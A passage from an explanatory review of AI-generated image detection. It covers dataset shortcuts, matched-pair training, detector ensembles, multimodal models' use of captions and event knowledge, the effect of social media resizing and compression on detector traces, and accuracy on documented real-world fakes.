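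GenImage has the same flaw, and Grommelt and colleagues used it to test whether detectors take the shortcut. When they compressed the generated images, detectors trained on GenImage began to accept them as photographs. Compression might simply have erased the generators' traces, so they repeated the test on photographs, which have none. They gave uncompressed photographs of faces to a detector trained on Midjourney images. It accepted 80.5% of them as PNGs, 94.8% after light JPEG compression (quality 95) and all of them after heavier compression (quality 60), which showed that it was treating compression as evidence that a picture was real.

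Image size was another shortcut. The generators in GenImage produce squares of four fixed sizes, while the photographs vary in size. The detector resizes every picture to 224×224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the original size. Grommelt and colleagues built a training set in which the real and generated images had the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, because their earlier score had come partly from recognising that size.

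Random compression during training, as in the ProGAN experiments, weakens the JPEG shortcut but does not remove it, because the photographs then go through JPEG's rounding twice and the generated images only once, and a network can learn that difference. High scores on GenImage may therefore partly reflect compression. Chivaran and Ni report near-perfect accuracy for networks small enough to run on a platform's entire traffic. But they trained and tested these networks on GenImage, and the preprocessing they describe resizes the images without equalising their compression.

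Classifiers can also use subject matter as a shortcut. Guillaro and colleagues ran existing detectors on two published test sets, each made up of photographs from one collection and generated counterparts. With the same detector and generator, the typical verdict could change from "real" to "fake" depending on which collection the test set used.

### Matched pairs

The most direct remedy is to make each generated training image from a photograph, so that the two differ almost only in the traces left by generation. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2019. They passed photographs of horses through a GAN-like network trained to reproduce its input, and used the copies as their generated training images. A spectrum classifier trained on these pairs averaged 94.0% on images from CycleGAN, although its training data included none.

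For B-Free, Guillaro and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 designed to replace a marked part of a picture. They marked nothing, so the model regenerated the same scene. They also made versions with one object replaced, and others with the original background restored around the new or regenerated object. From 51,517 photographs they made 309,102 generated images, which they used to fine-tune DINOv2. They cut large crops instead of resizing the images, because resizing can weaken fine traces. The table compares different kinds of training image by their average results on seven generators and three social media collections.

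| Generated images used in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New images made from a description of each photograph | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Photographs passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Photographs regenerated by the full diffusion process | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| The same, plus images with an object replaced by another of its kind | 0.980 | 92.2% |
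| The same, plus objects of other kinds and extra distortions | 0.993 | 96.4% |

When trained on new images made from descriptions, the detector already ranked pictures well, with an AUC of 0.935, but its scores were badly placed around the threshold of 0.5. On FLUX images, its AUC was 0.946 but its balanced accuracy was 51.5%. Training on matched pairs corrected most of this misplacement, which matters in practice because an operator facing an unknown generator has no labelled examples for choosing a new threshold.

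The B-Free training data also helped other detectors. RINE, an older detector built on CLIP, reached 83.2% balanced accuracy when trained on this data, compared with 65.0% when trained on ProGAN images.

*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that even matched pairs can contain a shortcut. The researchers passed photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, the second method in the table. The copies looked identical to the originals, but SAFE, an existing detector, flagged 93% of them. That share fell sharply when the researchers removed a small band of the highest frequencies. JPEG compression had stripped fine detail from the photographs, and the decoder had put some back. A network trained on such pairs could learn to treat rich fine detail as a sign that an image is generated, although high-quality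 photographs have it too.

Their method, DDA, closes this gap in three steps:

1. Pass the photograph through the encoder and decoder to make a copy.
2. Replace the copy's highest-frequency coefficients with those of the photograph.
3. Blend the two pixel by pixel, so that the result is r × photograph + (1 − r) × copy, with r chosen at random for each pair.

The result is labelled as generated even though it is nearly identical to the photograph. Chen and colleagues argue that a detector that can separate such close pairs should also separate photographs from generated images that resemble them less. They add that the decoder is usually the last stage of a diffusion generator, so later processing inside the generator rarely hides the decoder's traces.

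That argument assumes that future generators will leave traces like those of the decoders used in training. A detector trained only on reconstructions can become too closely tuned to their traces, a weakness that *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) calls "artifact bias". The paper proposes adding matched images from SRGAN, a GAN that restores detail to small pictures.

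### Combining several detectors

No single encoder, image size or training set works best on every kind of picture, so some recent systems combine several models. *HEDGE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines five fine-tuned models. Three use the DINOv3 encoder on 256×256-pixel images, with more training data or heavier distortions at each stage. A fourth uses the same encoder at 448×448 pixels to keep finer detail. The fifth uses MetaCLIP2, which learned from images paired with text, so it is likely to make different mistakes from the other four.

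HEDGE takes a weighted average of the five models' raw scores before converting to probabilities, because the conversion pushes all confident scores towards 0 or 1 and hides how strongly the models disagree. Two rules then adjust the result. If the high-resolution model disagrees with at least three of the other four, HEDGE ignores its score. If the high-resolution model and the MetaCLIP2 model both confidently contradict the average, HEDGE moves the average towards their scores.

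The system came fourth in a 2026 competition on detecting AI-generated images under realistic distortions. It averaged 98.3% balanced accuracy on five standard benchmarks and 96.8% on images collected from the web. But several of these benchmarks share sources with Wu and colleagues' training data. The table separates the web collections by whether they share sources with that data and gives B-Free's results for comparison.

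| Web collection | Shares sources with HEDGE's training data | HEDGE | B-Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | 99.9% | 78.3% |
| RRDataset | Yes | 99.9% | 69.5% |
| AIGIBench (average of two parts) | Yes | 99.1% | 82.3% |
| WildRF (average of three platforms) | No | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| SynthWildx (average of three generators) | No | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| BFree-Online | No | 82.1% | 87.1% |

HEDGE leads B-Free by an average of 9.4 points across all parts of these collections, and by 2.6 points on the parts with no shared sources. B-Free does better than HEDGE on BFree-Online, though Guillaro and colleagues introduced that collection alongside B-Free. Wu and colleagues attribute HEDGE's low score there to a high proportion of locally edited images, which their system was not designed to find.

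Combining models accounts for only a small part of HEDGE's performance. On the competition's undistorted images, HEDGE's best single model had an AUC of 0.987 and the full system 0.990. On distorted images, the figures were 0.897 and 0.909. Running five large models takes several times as much compute as running one, which is a reason not to use them on every upload.

### Judging plausibility

General multimodal models can use evidence that a specialised detector ignores. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight such models could tell if images from news events and online claims were real, and had them give a short reason. One image showed the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi K3 flagged it, citing the oddly shaped letters and flames and the sign's survival of the wildfire. GPT-5.6 classified it as real because the lighting and terrain looked right for a fire.

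The models also read the text around a picture. GPT-5.6 rejected a post about a train, citing the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the picture as plausible news footage after the researchers cropped the watermark out. Across 126 AI images that they could crop from a post or collage, cropping lowered the general models' recall by 12.8 points on average and raised that of visual detectors by 5 points. The general models' recall fell by nearly 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, and hardly changed where it removed neither.

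Much of the general models' success therefore comes from the post and from knowledge of the event rather than from the pixels. This helps a moderator who has the whole post, but a forger can crop out a watermark, and a model may lack information about an event that happened yesterday. Some models' training data may also have included a well-known fake along with its debunking.

Visual detectors and general models use different evidence, so they often miss different images. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of the 94 AI images that all ten visual detectors missed, and B-Free caught 79 of the AI images that Gemini missed. But flagging an image whenever either model flags it also combines their false alarms. Only 35 of 80 pairings of a visual detector with a general model had a higher balanced accuracy than the general model alone.

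### New generators and the limits of retraining

A detector trained on older generators fails on newer ones mainly because the new images lack the pattern it learned, so it classifies them as photographs. *GlobalForge* (2026) attributes this to local artefacts, which arise within small groups of neighbouring pixels and differ between generators because their upsampling and filtering differ. On undistorted images from a recent set of generators, UnivFD had a balanced accuracy of 50%, and NPR, which looks for traces of upsampling, had 54%. B-Free and DDA reached 84% and 85%. The GlobalForge detector smooths its internal features and makes each image patch draw on distant patches instead of adjacent ones, so it has to rely on the structure of the whole scene. Its two versions scored 88% and 89%.

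These results show that some traces carry over between generators. DDA's training images came only from Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, but it flagged 97% of the images in EvalGEN, a collection that includes generators which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. However, Guillaro and colleagues warn that B-Free will very likely fail on any future generator that produces images in a completely different way.

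Retraining works well when the training data lacks relevant examples or contains misleading ones. Adding images from a new generator teaches the detector to recognise that generator's traces, and removing misleading cues from the training data makes its scores more reliable on images from other generators. Retraining cannot help with a new generator until someone has collected images from it, and the detector may miss most of that generator's images in the meantime. It also cannot help when a platform has erased the traces or the generator left none.

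Training on recent data did not solve the problem for two detectors that Yu and colleagues built. They fine-tuned a modern encoder on three large collections, including images from social media. The better version averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight existing benchmarks, one of which came from the same collection as some of its training images. Its balanced accuracy fell to 60.6% on the researchers' own set of images from news events and online claims, because it flagged only 23% of the AI images. Its AUC also fell, so changing the threshold would not have fully restored its performance. The test images combined realistic scenes, small edits and quality loss from repeated sharing, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

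## What does sharing on a platform do to the traces?

Social media platforms usually store and display a smaller, more compressed copy of each uploaded image to save storage and bandwidth. The copy generally looks fine, but many of the traces that detectors rely on are too faint for a viewer to notice, and resizing and compression can weaken or erase them. People can also alter an image deliberately to evade detection, and a detector that withstands ordinary sharing may still fail when they do.

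### One image from upload to re-upload

Suppose a forger pastes a figure into a 4608×3456-pixel photograph, saves it at JPEG quality 93 and posts it on Facebook. Fontani's *How to Identify Social Media Images and Analyze Them with Amped Authenticate* shows what Facebook did to an ordinary photograph of that size and quality in a 2017 dataset. Facebook shrank the picture, removed the camera's metadata and the embedded thumbnail, and compressed the result at quality 71. JPEG quality settings usually run up to 100, and lower settings mean larger rounding steps.

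When a platform removes an image's metadata, it also removes any label stored there that marks the image as AI-generated. A watermark such as SynthID remains because it is in the pixels, although cropping may weaken it.

Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, measured more recent processing by sending images through three platforms' programming interfaces.

| Platform | Resizing | JPEG quality |
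|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Reduces width to 720 pixels if larger | 61 to 92, depending on the image |
| X | Reduces width to 1200 pixels if larger | 87 |
| Telegram | Reduces height to 800 pixels if larger | 85 |

Under Facebook's rule, the forged photograph would shrink to 720×540, so each new pixel would replace about 41 old ones. This resizing would destroy the pattern of the camera's colour filters and the block grid from the first save. Facebook would then compress the smaller copy, rounding its coefficients on a new grid. Platforms may also convert the file to another format before resizing it and enhance the image afterwards, according to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025).

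Anyone who downloads the picture gets this 720×540-pixel copy, often under a new file name. An examiner who finds the picture online starts with that copy, and the forger may be the only person who has the larger file.

If another user takes a screenshot instead, the phone resizes the picture to fit its display and saves the displayed pixels as a new file. On a 1080×1920-pixel screen, the picture might occupy 1080×810 pixels, with a caption, the app's buttons or blank borders around it. If a detector shrinks the screenshot to 224×224 pixels, the picture itself would fill only about 95 of the 224 rows.

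When the user uploads the screenshot to Facebook, the platform shrinks it to 720×1280 and compresses it. The picture inside is back at 720×540, but it has been resized twice more and JPEG-compressed again.

### Why fine detail disappears first

Shrinking an image removes detail too fine for the smaller pixel grid. For example, a generator's upsampling can leave a row of pixels with the values 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8. If software halves the width by averaging neighbouring pairs, the row becomes 0.9, 0.9 and the pattern disappears.

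Compression then rounds away much of the remaining fine detail. With the standard brightness table in libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library, the rounding step for the finest pattern is 14 at quality 93 and 57 at quality 71. A coefficient of 20 for that pattern becomes 14 at the higher quality and 0 at the lower one. The step for a block's average brightness only rises from 2 to 9, so the scene still looks right. *Beyond Artifacts* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the high-frequency differences between real and generated images shrink as the images go through more rounds of sharing and editing.

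Classical checks for edits vary in how well they work after an image is shared. Fontani, who works for the company that sells the software used, gives three examples. Someone had removed the water tank from a photograph of a firefighting helicopter, and a check for JPEG traces found the edit before the photograph was uploaded to Twitter but not afterward. In another picture, someone had covered a person with copied flowers, and a search for copied regions still worked after the upload to Twitter, though it found fewer matching points. A shadow check exposed a drone that an artist had added to a video, even in a screenshot from YouTube. These are single cases, not measured error rates, but they fit the way the checks work.

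### Detectors before and after sharing

The TrueFake dataset contains 600,000 images, of which 180,000 are copies shared through Telegram, Facebook and X. Dell'Anna and colleagues made these copies by sending the same 20,000 photographs and 40,000 generated images through each platform. The visible changes were small. On Facebook, the average squared difference between the pixels before and after sharing was 17.6, which corresponds to about 4 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

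The researchers trained six detectors on unshared images from two photo collections and two generators, then tested them on images from eight generators. The table averages the results across photo collections and generators, and the results for shared images are also averaged across platforms.

| Detector | Recall, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
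|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-D | 93% → 91% | 3% → 6% | 95% → 92% |
| R50-ND | 79% → 76% | 0% → 3% | 89% → 86% |
| P2G | 91% → 56% | 0% → 0% | 95% → 78% |
| R50-E2P | 85% → 65% | 2% → 9% | 91% → 78% |
| MISLNet | 61% → 70% | 2% → 39% | 79% → 66% |
| NPR | 60% → 12% | 1% → 0% | 80% → 56% |

NPR, which looks for traces of upsampling in neighbouring pixels, lost the most recall. On images from StyleGAN2, one of the generators in its training data, recall fell from 100% to 4% or less on every platform. X leaves images of 768×768 pixels or smaller unchanged, so its results help show whether the platforms' changes to images caused the loss. For 512×512 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, NPR's recall was still 43% after sharing on X, but it fell to 8% after Facebook and 6% after Telegram.

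MISLNet's recall rose only because it began to flag images of both kinds more often, including 39% of the photographs. An operator who tracked only recall would think sharing had improved the detector.

CLIP-D and P2G both use the CLIP encoder, but only CLIP-D's training included compressed images. P2G's recall on images from the original StyleGAN fell from 92% to 11% after the images were shared on Facebook, while CLIP-D's fell only from 99% to 98%. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so training on compressed images may not explain the whole gap. However, CLIP-D wrongly flagged 21% of the photographs in a collection of portraits after they were shared on Facebook, up from 5% before.

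### Controlled tests of compression and resizing

Platforms resize and compress images together, so researchers also test each operation separately. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on posters, receipts, tables and other text-heavy images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best of five specialised detectors, NPR, had 81% recall and a false-positive rate of 3%. After JPEG compression at quality 65, its recall was close to zero in all six image categories. Shrinking the images to 112×112 pixels did less harm, and blurring them did almost none.

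If NPR depended only on fine detail, blurring should have worsened its performance too. File format may partly explain the result, as it did with GenImage, because the generated images were PNGs and some of the genuine ones were JPEGs.

Training a detector to use larger structures can help, but heavy compression can create false structure. In *FAIR*, Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2026) retrained the final layer of two detectors with an extra input describing each scene's overall layout, then removed that input before testing. At JPEG quality 95, this raised the accuracy of PatchCraft, which relies on fine texture, by 18.55 points, but at quality 50 the retrained PatchCraft did worse than the original. Haque and colleagues suggest that it treated the edges of JPEG's 8×8 blocks as structure in the scene. The other detector, AIDE, improved at every quality. The study used GenImage, so the gain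 at quality 95 may partly reflect that dataset's format shortcut.

JPEG compression alone now affects some newer detectors less than resizing or added noise does. In the *GlobalForge* tests, compression changed the balanced accuracy of B-Free and DDA by less than 0.1 points. Resizing lowered B-Free's balanced accuracy from 84% to 74%, and added noise lowered DDA's from 85% to 71%.

### Repeated sharing and recapture

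Viral images usually go through more than one round of processing. The GlobalForge paper tested detectors on images put through up to five random operations in a row, such as compression, resizing, blur and colour changes. After five, B-Free's balanced accuracy was 73% and DDA's was 69%. GlobalForge's own detector fell from 88% to 80% with one pretrained encoder and from 89% to 69% with another, so its design did not guarantee robustness.

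*So-Fake* (2025) simulated sharing between platforms by resizing images twice and compressing them three times, the last time at JPEG quality 75. The detectors had to decide whether an image was real, fully generated or partly edited, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.9% for EFFORT, the best of the six existing detectors in the test, and from 72.0% to 65.9% for the researchers' own system.

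In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images through services including WhatsApp, WeChat, Instagram and X, two to six times each. They also recaptured the images by scanning or photographing prints, or by photographing screens and projections. The table gives recall for four specialised detectors, which the researchers had fine-tuned on part of the same dataset, and for GPT-4o, an older general multimodal model.

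| Detector | Original files | After repeated sharing | After recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 69% |

SAFE had the highest recall on the original files but almost none after sharing. DIRE still worked after repeated sharing, but not after recapture. A camera or scanner produces every pixel of a recaptured image, so the image can carry the traces of a genuine photograph even if its scene was generated. AIDE, which combines fine detail with CLIP's description of the content, was the most stable, but it also wrongly flagged 21% of the original photographs.

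Content-based features can partly survive both sharing and recapture. In *Simplicity Prevails* (2026), a simple classifier using MetaCLIP2 features was about 72% accurate on the same dataset after either one. SAFE and NPR, this time without fine-tuning, flagged fewer than 1% of the generated images.

### Training on shared images

The usual remedy is to train detectors on images that have been through the same processing. To count AI-generated profile pictures on Twitter, for example, researchers trained their own detector on images prepared with the platform's processing steps (*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, 2024). Dell'Anna and colleagues cite an earlier study of faces in which fine-tuning on shared images helped preserve accuracy. But fine-tuning can also make a network lose what it learned from unshared images, so the training has to guard against this.

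Developers can imitate a platform's processing when they cannot upload enough material. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) tested this with deepfake videos and the compression used by Facebook and YouTube. Fine-tuning networks on videos with imitated compression made them much better at recognizing genuine videos, with gains similar to those from fine-tuning on videos that had really been shared. But the imitation was consistently less effective for one type of manipulation.

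The benefit for still images is harder to isolate. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) reports an average improvement of 26.87% in AUC under real-world conditions, but simulated damage was only one of several changes to the detectors and their training. GlobalForge offers a cleaner comparison. Part of its training pushes the network to produce similar features for an image and a damaged copy of it. Without that part, average balanced accuracy on its damage tests fell from 85.8% to 82.6%.

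Training of this kind has to be repeated when platforms change their processing, which Dell'Anna and colleagues say happens frequently. Platforms also do not disclose what they do to images, and no training set can include every route an image might take between them. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, therefore tried to make better use of the copies of an image that are already online. They collected 9,646 copies of 162 viral images. About half the copies were cropped, and most of the JPEGs had a quality between 70 and 95. A single detector could give very different scores to copies of the same image, and the oldest or largest copy was not always the least damaged.

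Their method, QuAD, estimates the quality of each copy and corrects its detector score accordingly:

corrected score = log(P(score | generated, quality) ÷ P(score | real, quality))

The two probabilities measure how likely that score would be for a generated image and for a real one of the same quality. In a badly damaged copy they are nearly equal, so the corrected score is close to zero and the copy has little influence. QuAD adds up the corrected scores and classifies the image as generated if the total is positive. This treats the copies as independent evidence, which they are not, but balanced accuracy was still about 8% higher on average than with the mean of the original scores. QuAD cannot help with a new image that has only one copy online.

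## How accurate are detectors on images that have circulated online?

Detectors miss a large share of the manipulated images that people have shared online. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on WildAIGC-Bench, a set of images that had circulated alongside news events and online claims. The best system found 60% of the AI-generated and AI-edited images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Most others did much worse. Six months earlier, Chrysidis and colleagues had tested six systems on a larger but less carefully checked collection from X and found that recall fell between 2023 and 2025.

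### Results on documented fakes

Yu and colleagues used several AI models to search news sites, fact-checks and social media posts for candidate images. People then checked each image and kept it only if there was evidence that AI had generated or altered that particular image. The evidence could be a creator's admission, the original photograph, a generator's visible mark or a fact-checker's investigation. The researchers did not use detectors to select images, which could have excluded fakes that detectors miss.

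The final dataset contained 600 AI images and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Some of the AI images were not meant to deceive, such as those from a fashion campaign that the retailer Mango openly described as AI-made.

Ten of the 24 systems were visual detectors, which give each image a score. Six were forensic multimodal models, trained to detect fakes and, in most cases, to explain their verdicts. The other eight were general multimodal models. When a picture came from a screenshot of a post or a collage, the main results are for the cropped picture alone.

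| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual detectors (average of 10)** | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| **Forensic multimodal models (average of 6)** | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| **General multimodal models (average of 8)** | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
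| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |

FakeVLM had the highest recall of all 24 systems, but only because it flagged more than half of all the images, including nearly half the photographs. On average, the general models missed fewer AI images and wrongly flagged fewer photographs than the other two groups. But the groups overlap. B-Free had a higher balanced accuracy than five of the six forensic models, and GPT-5.6 missed more AI images than FakeVLM or UniGenDet.

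The order of the top two systems is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 76.8% to 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, in first place, and 74.8% to 79.5% for Kimi K3, in second. Some web pages supplied many images, and when Yu and colleagues gave each page equal weight, balanced accuracy fell for 23 of the 24 systems, usually by only a few points.

Yu and colleagues gave the general models one image and a prompt, with no links or reference pictures, and turned extended reasoning off or set it low wherever they could. A moderator who let the same models reason for longer or search the web might get better results.

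### Why older benchmarks gave higher scores

All ten visual detectors scored lower on WildAIGC-Bench than their average across eight older benchmarks, by 5 to 36 points. PE-518, the better of the two detectors that Yu and colleagues built, had the second-largest drop, from 95.0% to 60.6%, while B-Free fell from 86.9% to 66.6%. Nearly all of the loss came from missed AI images. The share of AI images detected fell by 21 to 70 points, while five of the ten detectors became more accurate on photographs.

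The difference has a lot to do with how researchers found the images. It is not simply between laboratory images and real ones, because several of the older benchmarks also used images from the web. For SynthWildX and WildRF, researchers searched social networks for pictures tagged as AI-generated. The ITW-SM images came from accounts and communities known for posting AI images, according to *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*. People who label their work as AI-made have no reason to hide it, and they mostly post whole generated scenes. People who alter part of a photograph to win an argument, for example by removing a car, don't tag the result as AI-made.

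B-Free's results fit this explanation. Guillaro and colleagues, who developed it, reported 95.6% balanced accuracy on SynthWildX. Yu and colleagues got the same figure when they ran it, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the drop on WildAIGC-Bench. Guillaro and colleagues also reported an average accuracy of about 92% on 1,400 real and fake images that had gone viral, even many days after the first post. That test is closer to WildAIGC-Bench, but it included several copies of each picture, so it covered far fewer than 1,400 different pictures.

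PE-518 may have had another advantage on the older benchmarks because it was built on Perception Encoder, a recent general-purpose image encoder. *Simplicity Prevails* found that a single linear layer on top of this encoder was 95.9% accurate on Chameleon, a benchmark of images from online art communities, even though the only AI images used to train the layer came from one old version of Stable Diffusion. The paper's explanation is that recent encoders were trained on web data that already contained many AI images. Pages from Civitai and Liblib, two sites for sharing AI art, became much more common in a public web archive from 2023 onwards, and Chameleon includes images from both. The researchers could not retrain an encoder without such images to test this explanation. If it is right, a high score on Chameleon partly reflects the encoder's earlier exposure to AI art, which would help little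 in detecting a small edit to a press photograph.

### Images that most systems missed

For 222 of the 600 AI images (37%), at least 18 of the 24 systems wrongly classified the image as real. On 96 of these, at least three-quarters of the systems in each of the three groups were wrong, and on eight, all 24 systems were wrong.

Many of the hardest cases were real photographs with a limited change. Twenty-two systems accepted as real a photograph of Australian ministers with luxury clothing and logos added, and 20 accepted a picture of a real flyover in Mumbai with a bus added so that it looked stuck where the lanes narrow. Only one system flagged an image from low-resolution footage that someone had sharpened with AI, which added details of a face and clothing that were not in the recording. Wholly generated scenes could also be hard to detect. Sixteen systems accepted a fabricated aerial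 view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica.

A system might miss an edit only because it is cautious about flagging images. To examine this, Yu and colleagues paired 20 AI edits with the original photographs. A system got a pair right only if it flagged the edit and accepted the original. Most systems accepted both versions in 17 pairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with eight pairs right, and PE-518 got none right. In one pair that no system got right, the edit had removed two parked vehicles from outside a shop, and the edited photograph had been used as evidence that a fire hazard there was gone.

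The detectors responded little to the edits. B-Free scored the edit higher than the original in 13 of the 20 pairs, the best three detectors did so in 14, and PE-518 did so in only nine. Coin tosses would average ten and reach 14 or more about 6% of the time. When an edit scores no higher than its original, no threshold can flag the edit without also flagging the original.

Twenty pairs are too few to rank the systems by how well they find edits, and the pairs include only edits whose originals someone tracked down. But the low scores agree with the much larger localisation tests, in which networks did poorly on ordinary-looking edits made with new tools.

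### Captions, visible marks and knowledge of events

General models' recall fell when Yu and colleagues cropped 126 AI images out of posts and collages, because these models get some of their advantage from what surrounds a picture. The table groups the results by what the crop removed.

| What the crop removed | Images | General models | Forensic models | Visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
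| A visible sign of AI generation | 25 | −23.0 | −2.0 | +3.6 |
| Text describing the claim | 44 | −10.8 | +12.1 | +5.2 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 | −6.9 | +5.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 | +2.9 | +4.6 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 | +8.3 | +8.0 |

*Change in recall after cropping, in percentage points.*

A watermark or disclosure directly reveals that an image is AI-generated or manipulated, while a caption gives a model a claim to check. One post showed two pictures of cricketers with a caption placing them at a 2026 final. GPT-5.6 doubted that the players had been together at that match and flagged the post. Without the caption, it accepted the same pictures because the lighting and the players' interactions looked natural.

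Cropping raised the visual detectors' recall in every row, presumably because text and app buttons no longer took up part of the image they analysed. Cropping also enlarges the picture within a detector's fixed input size, so Yu and colleagues also tested posts with the surroundings blurred and the picture at its original scale. PE-518 found 13 of the 126 AI images in the full posts, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 after cropping. Both the surroundings and the scale seem to matter, but the differences are only a few images.

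A model can also use background information about a place or event when the post contains no useful clues. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified a picture of Disney World under floodwater as fake, citing generic woodland in place of parts of Main Street. GPT-5.6 classified the same picture as real, citing its coherent reflections and architecture. Several models classified a picture of a giant octopus on a beach as fake, citing the animal's size and anatomy. These explanations are weaker evidence than the cropping test because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

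Knowledge of a famous photograph can also mislead a model. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 edited versions of well-known pictures. Most of the edits contradict one fact that a model could know, and a typical one puts a person at an event that happened after that person's death. The fake Pentagon photograph with Osama bin Laden is a similar edit. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 66% of the edits, Kimi K3 46% and GPT-5.6 41%, and each accepted about 95% of the unedited originals.

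The errors suggest that the models often relied on their memory of the original image. In one test, Bao and colleagues replaced a public figure's face with an invented one and asked who was in the picture. Kimi K3 still named the public figure in 62% of its responses. On items where it could tell from the face alone that this was someone else, it judged the whole photograph authentic 64% of the time.

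Giving the models a caption with the true event and date did not make them better at identifying what was wrong. The same caption did help all 21 models in that test when Bao and colleagues also cropped the picture to remove its familiar composition. Cropping hurt detection in the other study because it removed a claim that the model could check, but it helped here because it removed a scene that the model would otherwise recognise and trust. Prompting Gemini to check people, objects and dates raised its detection rate to 81% but lowered its accuracy on originals from 95% to 88%.

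### Three years of misleading images on X

The study by Chrysidis and colleagues can show whether detection is getting harder, unlike WildAIGC-Bench, which is a single snapshot. Its dataset, CONVEX, pairs posts on X with notes that contributors to the site's Community Notes wrote about them between January 2021 and January 2026 because they considered the posts misleading. It includes 66,135 pairs about images. The researchers sorted the pairs into three categories by combining a keyword search of each note with the output of Gemma 3, an AI model that was given the post, the note and the image.

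| Category | Share of image pairs | Median time to first note | Posts where raters agreed on a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 9.4 hours | 28.4% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 8.5 hours | 30.4% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 11.7 hours | 30.5% |

AI-generated images took the longest to receive a first note. They were also, on average, 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of posts by likes, reposts and replies as in the whole collection. The times in the table cover only the period until someone wrote the first note. X does not display a note until enough raters with different political views agree on it.

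The proportions cover only posts that contributors chose to write about and that were still online when the researchers collected them, so they don't measure how common each kind of image is on X.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested detection on all 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned photographs from the same years. They left out the edited category.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
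|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

As in WildAIGC-Bench, the general models (the last three rows) were more accurate than the specialised detectors. Gemma's score may be too high because Gemma 3 also helped to label the images. It could read the note when labelling and saw only the image when tested, but any mistake it made both times would count as a correct answer.

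Recall fell over time for every system. RINE found 74.7% of the AI-generated images from the first half of 2023 and 39.3% of those from the second half of 2025. B-Free fell from 70.7% to 41.7%, Gemma from 82.2% to 62.2%, and Grok from 61.1% to 45.7%. The systems did not change between periods, so the fall must come from the images or their labels. Newer generators are the most likely cause. False-positive rates stayed within a narrow range, which makes a general loss of image quality on X a less likely explanation, since that would probably have affected results on real photographs too.

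B-Free's recall on images from late 2025 is close to the 36.3% it reached on WildAIGC-Bench. Its overall recall in CONVEX is higher, at 52.7%, partly because that figure includes older images and ones that are easier to detect.

Regular retraining can slow this decline, but so far it has helped more with new generators than with images from the web. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) built a program that collects AI images from fact-checks, and gathered 2,884 from 2025. In a hand-checked sample, about 92% of the labels were right. They combined these images with others from 19 generators to retrain versions of two detectors, RINE and SPAI, that had already been trained on AI images posted on Twitter. Average accuracy across nine test sets rose from 72.5% to 80.5% for RINE and from 75.5% to 84.6%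 for SPAI.

RINE improved mostly on images taken directly from recent generators. On the researchers' own set of these, its accuracy rose from 72% to 92%. On the four sets meant to represent real-world conditions, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3. SPAI gained more on some of those sets, including 11 points on Deepfake-Eval, but lost 2 on ITW-SM. Training on generator images alone made RINE less accurate on three of the four real-world sets, so the images collected from fact-checks were useful.

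### Why B-Free's false-positive rates differ

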